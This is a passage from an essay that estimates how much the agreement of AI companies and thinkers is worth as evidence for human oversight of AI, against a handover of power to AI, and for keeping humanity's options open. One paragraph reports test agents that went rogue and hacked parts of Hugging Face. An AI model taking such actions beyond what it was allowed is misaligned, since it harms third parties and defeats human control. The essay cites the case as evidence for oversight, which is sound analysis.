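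His distinction is clear for a single car journey but less clear for a whole society. Suppose a city lets an AI system plan its bus routes, then its police patrols, then its budget. The council can approve each of these tasks by a proper vote, yet after ten years the councillors may no longer understand enough to overrule the system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, similarly fears a world in which nobody can understand finance, politics or science any more. So two people can agree that AI should never govern but disagree about whether it is governing this city.

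There is also reason to doubt that the executives' statements show what they believe, since all of them would have had a motive to speak up for human control whatever they thought. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei accusing his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant that they talk about human control without doing anything different in their products. Amodei had commercial interests of his own, since Anthropic had gone public only the week before. Mills also reports that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of a handover was feeding a public backlash.

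Ball argues that a different kind of agreement lies behind the dispute. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, reports a lecture at Harvard in which he described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said people share this view because they think this outcome is inevitable rather than good. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), and told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles and that some people there do think the outcome is good.

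That is agreement about a forecast, and people can expect an outcome without approving of it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at a large AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived. She adds that many people in San Francisco regard it as one of the better outcomes. This is her impression after three weeks of living there, not a count, but it suggests that people who talk about a handover may be comparing it with extinction rather than with lasting human control.

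The table sets out four positions on the two questions that the dispute runs together.

| Position | Should AI accept oversight for now? | Should people stay in charge for good? |
|---|---|---|
| People should always govern themselves | Yes | Yes |
| People should hand over power once AI systems have earned it | Yes | No |
| A handover is coming, but it is a bad thing | Yes | Yes, though it won't happen |
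| People should hand over power now | No | No |

People in the first three rows can all sign a statement that AI should accept human oversight for now. Maya could sign it alongside the nine colleagues who disagree with her about an eventual handover. Their signatures would show that they agree on a precaution to take while nobody can check an AI system's values, but not that they agree on a final goal.

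OpenAI has also taken a position on the goal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman described human control as a core belief and gave it as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Someone who wanted oversight only until AI systems had proved themselves would have no reason to want a permanent limit.

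### What the agreement on oversight is worth

The precaution and the goal need separate estimates. Suppose the reader thinks each company would have adopted its rule with probability 0.95 if the precaution were right, and between 0.7 and 0.95 if it were wrong. Each rule then gives a likelihood ratio between 1 and about 1.4 in favor of the precaution. Because the companies share so much, she might count them as one and a half independent sources, which gives a combined ratio of at most about 1.6.

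The people in the second row of the table could add more evidence. Someone who would like AI systems to take over eventually has a motive to find oversight unnecessary, so if she accepts it anyway, her view is harder to explain by a simple preference for her own species. If the reader thinks such people would accept the precaution with probability 0.8 if it were right and 0.4 if it were wrong, their agreement doubles the odds that it is right. But nobody has counted these people or established that they do accept it, so the low end of the range gives their agreement no weight. The odds for the precaution are then multiplied by between 1 and about 3, which would move a reader who starts at 50% to between 50% and 75%.

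She may well be more confident than that for reasons that don't depend on agreement. According to The Harvard Crimson, in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident like this is direct evidence that people need to be able to stop an AI system. She can count it once, but not again each time a researcher cites it as a reason for oversight.

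The evidence for the goal of leaving people in charge permanently is mixed. She might put the executives' public support for it at between 1 and 1.5, and the reported private support for a handover at between 0.7 and 1, where a figure below 1 counts against the goal. Multiplying the two gives a range from 0.7 to 1.5. Her probability would end up between 41% and 60%, so she can't tell whether the evidence should raise or lower it.

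### Keeping options open

Many people who write about the long-term future argue that humanity should avoid irreversible commitments and think carefully before settling on what to value. This agreement is among the people who wrote three well-known proposals and those who accept them.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target for a very powerful AI system that he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would act on the wishes people would agree on if they were better informed and had reflected more. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described a "long reflection" in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, and only then take its time to decide what kind of future to aim for.

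In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe and room for many moral outlooks. Many possible futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. He also thinks people should assume that they have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake.

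These proposals differ in who does the thinking. In Yudkowsky's, an AI system predicts what people would conclude after reflection and acts on that prediction. In a long reflection, people would do the thinking themselves, perhaps over many generations. Viatopia describes a society and doesn't require a separate period of reflection. A reader could consistently like one of these proposals and reject another. For instance, OpenAI's warning about models that privately decide what future society should choose seems to count against an AI system that acts on its own prediction of people's wishes, but not against people reflecting for a century.

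### Separate discoveries or one line of descent

The three did not reach their similar conclusions independently; if they had, their agreement would be fairly strong evidence. MacAskill writes in a footnote that the long reflection is one proposal for what viatopia might look like, so he developed his idea with the earlier one in mind. In 2009 he and Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Ord worked at an Oxford institute directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who discussed coherent extrapolated volition at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and had written about the ethics of AI with Yudkowsky.

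The three ideas therefore seem to share an origin rather than being separate discoveries. A later idea can still add evidence if its author examined the earlier ones and rejected parts of them, like the student in Barnett's example who checks an answer before copying it. MacAskill did some of this checking. He argued with Moorhouse that reflection probably won't lead everyone to the same values, and he still concluded that people should keep their options open. His support for keeping options open therefore doesn't depend on believing that reflection will lead to agreement.

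He also words the proposal so that people with different theories of morality can accept it. He suggests that where a moral realist talks about the correct moral view, an anti-realist can think of the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection. This makes the agreement less dependent on an unsettled theory, but also makes it partly agreement on wording only, since the realist hopes to discover something that already exists and the anti-realist expects to work out what she herself wants.

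An older argument from outside this family supports the part about keeping options open. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that no generation has the right to bind the next, and that every law and constitution should therefore lapse after about 19 years. His argument rests on the rights of the living, not on ignorance of the best future, so it could hold even if MacAskill's is mistaken. Madison replied that a government revised so often would lose people's respect, and that some debts and public works benefit later generations. His objection still applies, because a treaty against dangerous AI may work only if nobody expects it to lapse.

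### Whether reflection has a single end point

Some critics in the alignment field say there is no neutral procedure for finding out what people would want on reflection. Someone has to decide how long the reflection lasts, which arguments people hear, and whom they talk to. A woman who spent ten years reflecting in a monastery might end up with different values than if she had spent them in a laboratory, and her present values may not settle which version of her is the better guide. On this view, whoever designs the procedure leaves some of their own values in the result. Not all of these critics think this is a disaster, since some procedures may still be much better than others, but they want designers to admit that they are making these choices.

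Defenders of coherent extrapolated volition reply that the remaining differences may not matter much. They expect reflection to lead people to agree on questions such as whether slavery is wrong. People may still disagree on questions closer to which flavour of ice cream is best, but there each person can have what they like. This reply works for ice cream, but not for a question like how much a hen's suffering matters. A person who thinks it matters a great deal can't be satisfied by keeping no hens herself while her neighbour keeps a million in cages.

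Leibo and colleagues go further and don't expect reflection to remove deep disagreement at all. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, highlights another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's reasons for doubt. People currently avoid very unusual moral views partly because others would think badly of them. Without that pressure, their views could diverge, so some of today's agreement may result from living close together.

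These doubts weaken the case for reflecting first more than the case for keeping options open. If reflection has many possible end points, we can't count on it to reach the right answer, and whoever chooses the procedure will partly decide the values it was supposed to leave open. But people who expect to go on disagreeing still have a reason to keep options open, because none of them wants a rival to make the decision permanent.

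The agreement also weakens when the claim becomes a plan. Brobin lists MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open, which include preventing a permanent autocracy, delaying the use of resources in space, making treaties explicitly temporary and slowing an explosion in AI capabilities. One way to prevent autocracy would be to make sure democratic countries win the race to build advanced AI, but a government racing to win would find it hard to slow down as well. Two people who both want to keep options open could therefore disagree about which matters more.

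Waiting has drawbacks too, and they may not fall on the people who recommend it. A century of reflection would give a philosopher more of the work she enjoys but do nothing for a hen in a cage. Someone who already follows a religion's teaching on how to live may see no reason to treat the question as open. If a few hundred such believers said they still wanted to avoid irreversible decisions, perhaps because they feared that other people's values would win, their agreement would be stronger evidence than that of another effective altruist.

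A cautious reader can treat the three proposals as one source with a ratio of 1.2, because thoughtful people who are unsure of their values will tend to recommend more thought whether or not it is the best policy. A generous reader can count MacAskill's revision and Jefferson's argument as enough to make two independent sources, each with a ratio of 2, for a combined ratio of 4. Starting from 50%, the cautious reader would move to about 55% and the generous reader to 80%. The result depends most on the number of independent sources, which readers have to judge from history and not from a survey. These estimates are for the claim that people should avoid irreversible commitments while they think. For the bolder claim that reflection would bring everyone to the same correct values, the ratio is close to 1, since even MacAskill doubts it.

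### The three results side by side

| Claim | Whose agreement | Likelihood ratio | A reader who starts at 50% ends at | Evidence that would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should have some compassion for those it affects | About 100 voters on the EA Forum | 1 to 2 | 50% to 67% | An anonymous survey of randomly chosen alignment researchers, with cases where compassion conflicts with what a user wants |
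| AI should accept human oversight for now | Two companies, through their rules, and possibly staff who favour a later handover | 1 to 3 | 50% to 75% | Private interviews that show whether people who favour a handover accept oversight today, and why |
| Humanity should keep its options open while it reflects | The authors of three related proposals and their supporters | 1.2 to 4 | 55% to 80% | The answers of people who have never read these authors, including some who think they already know the right values |
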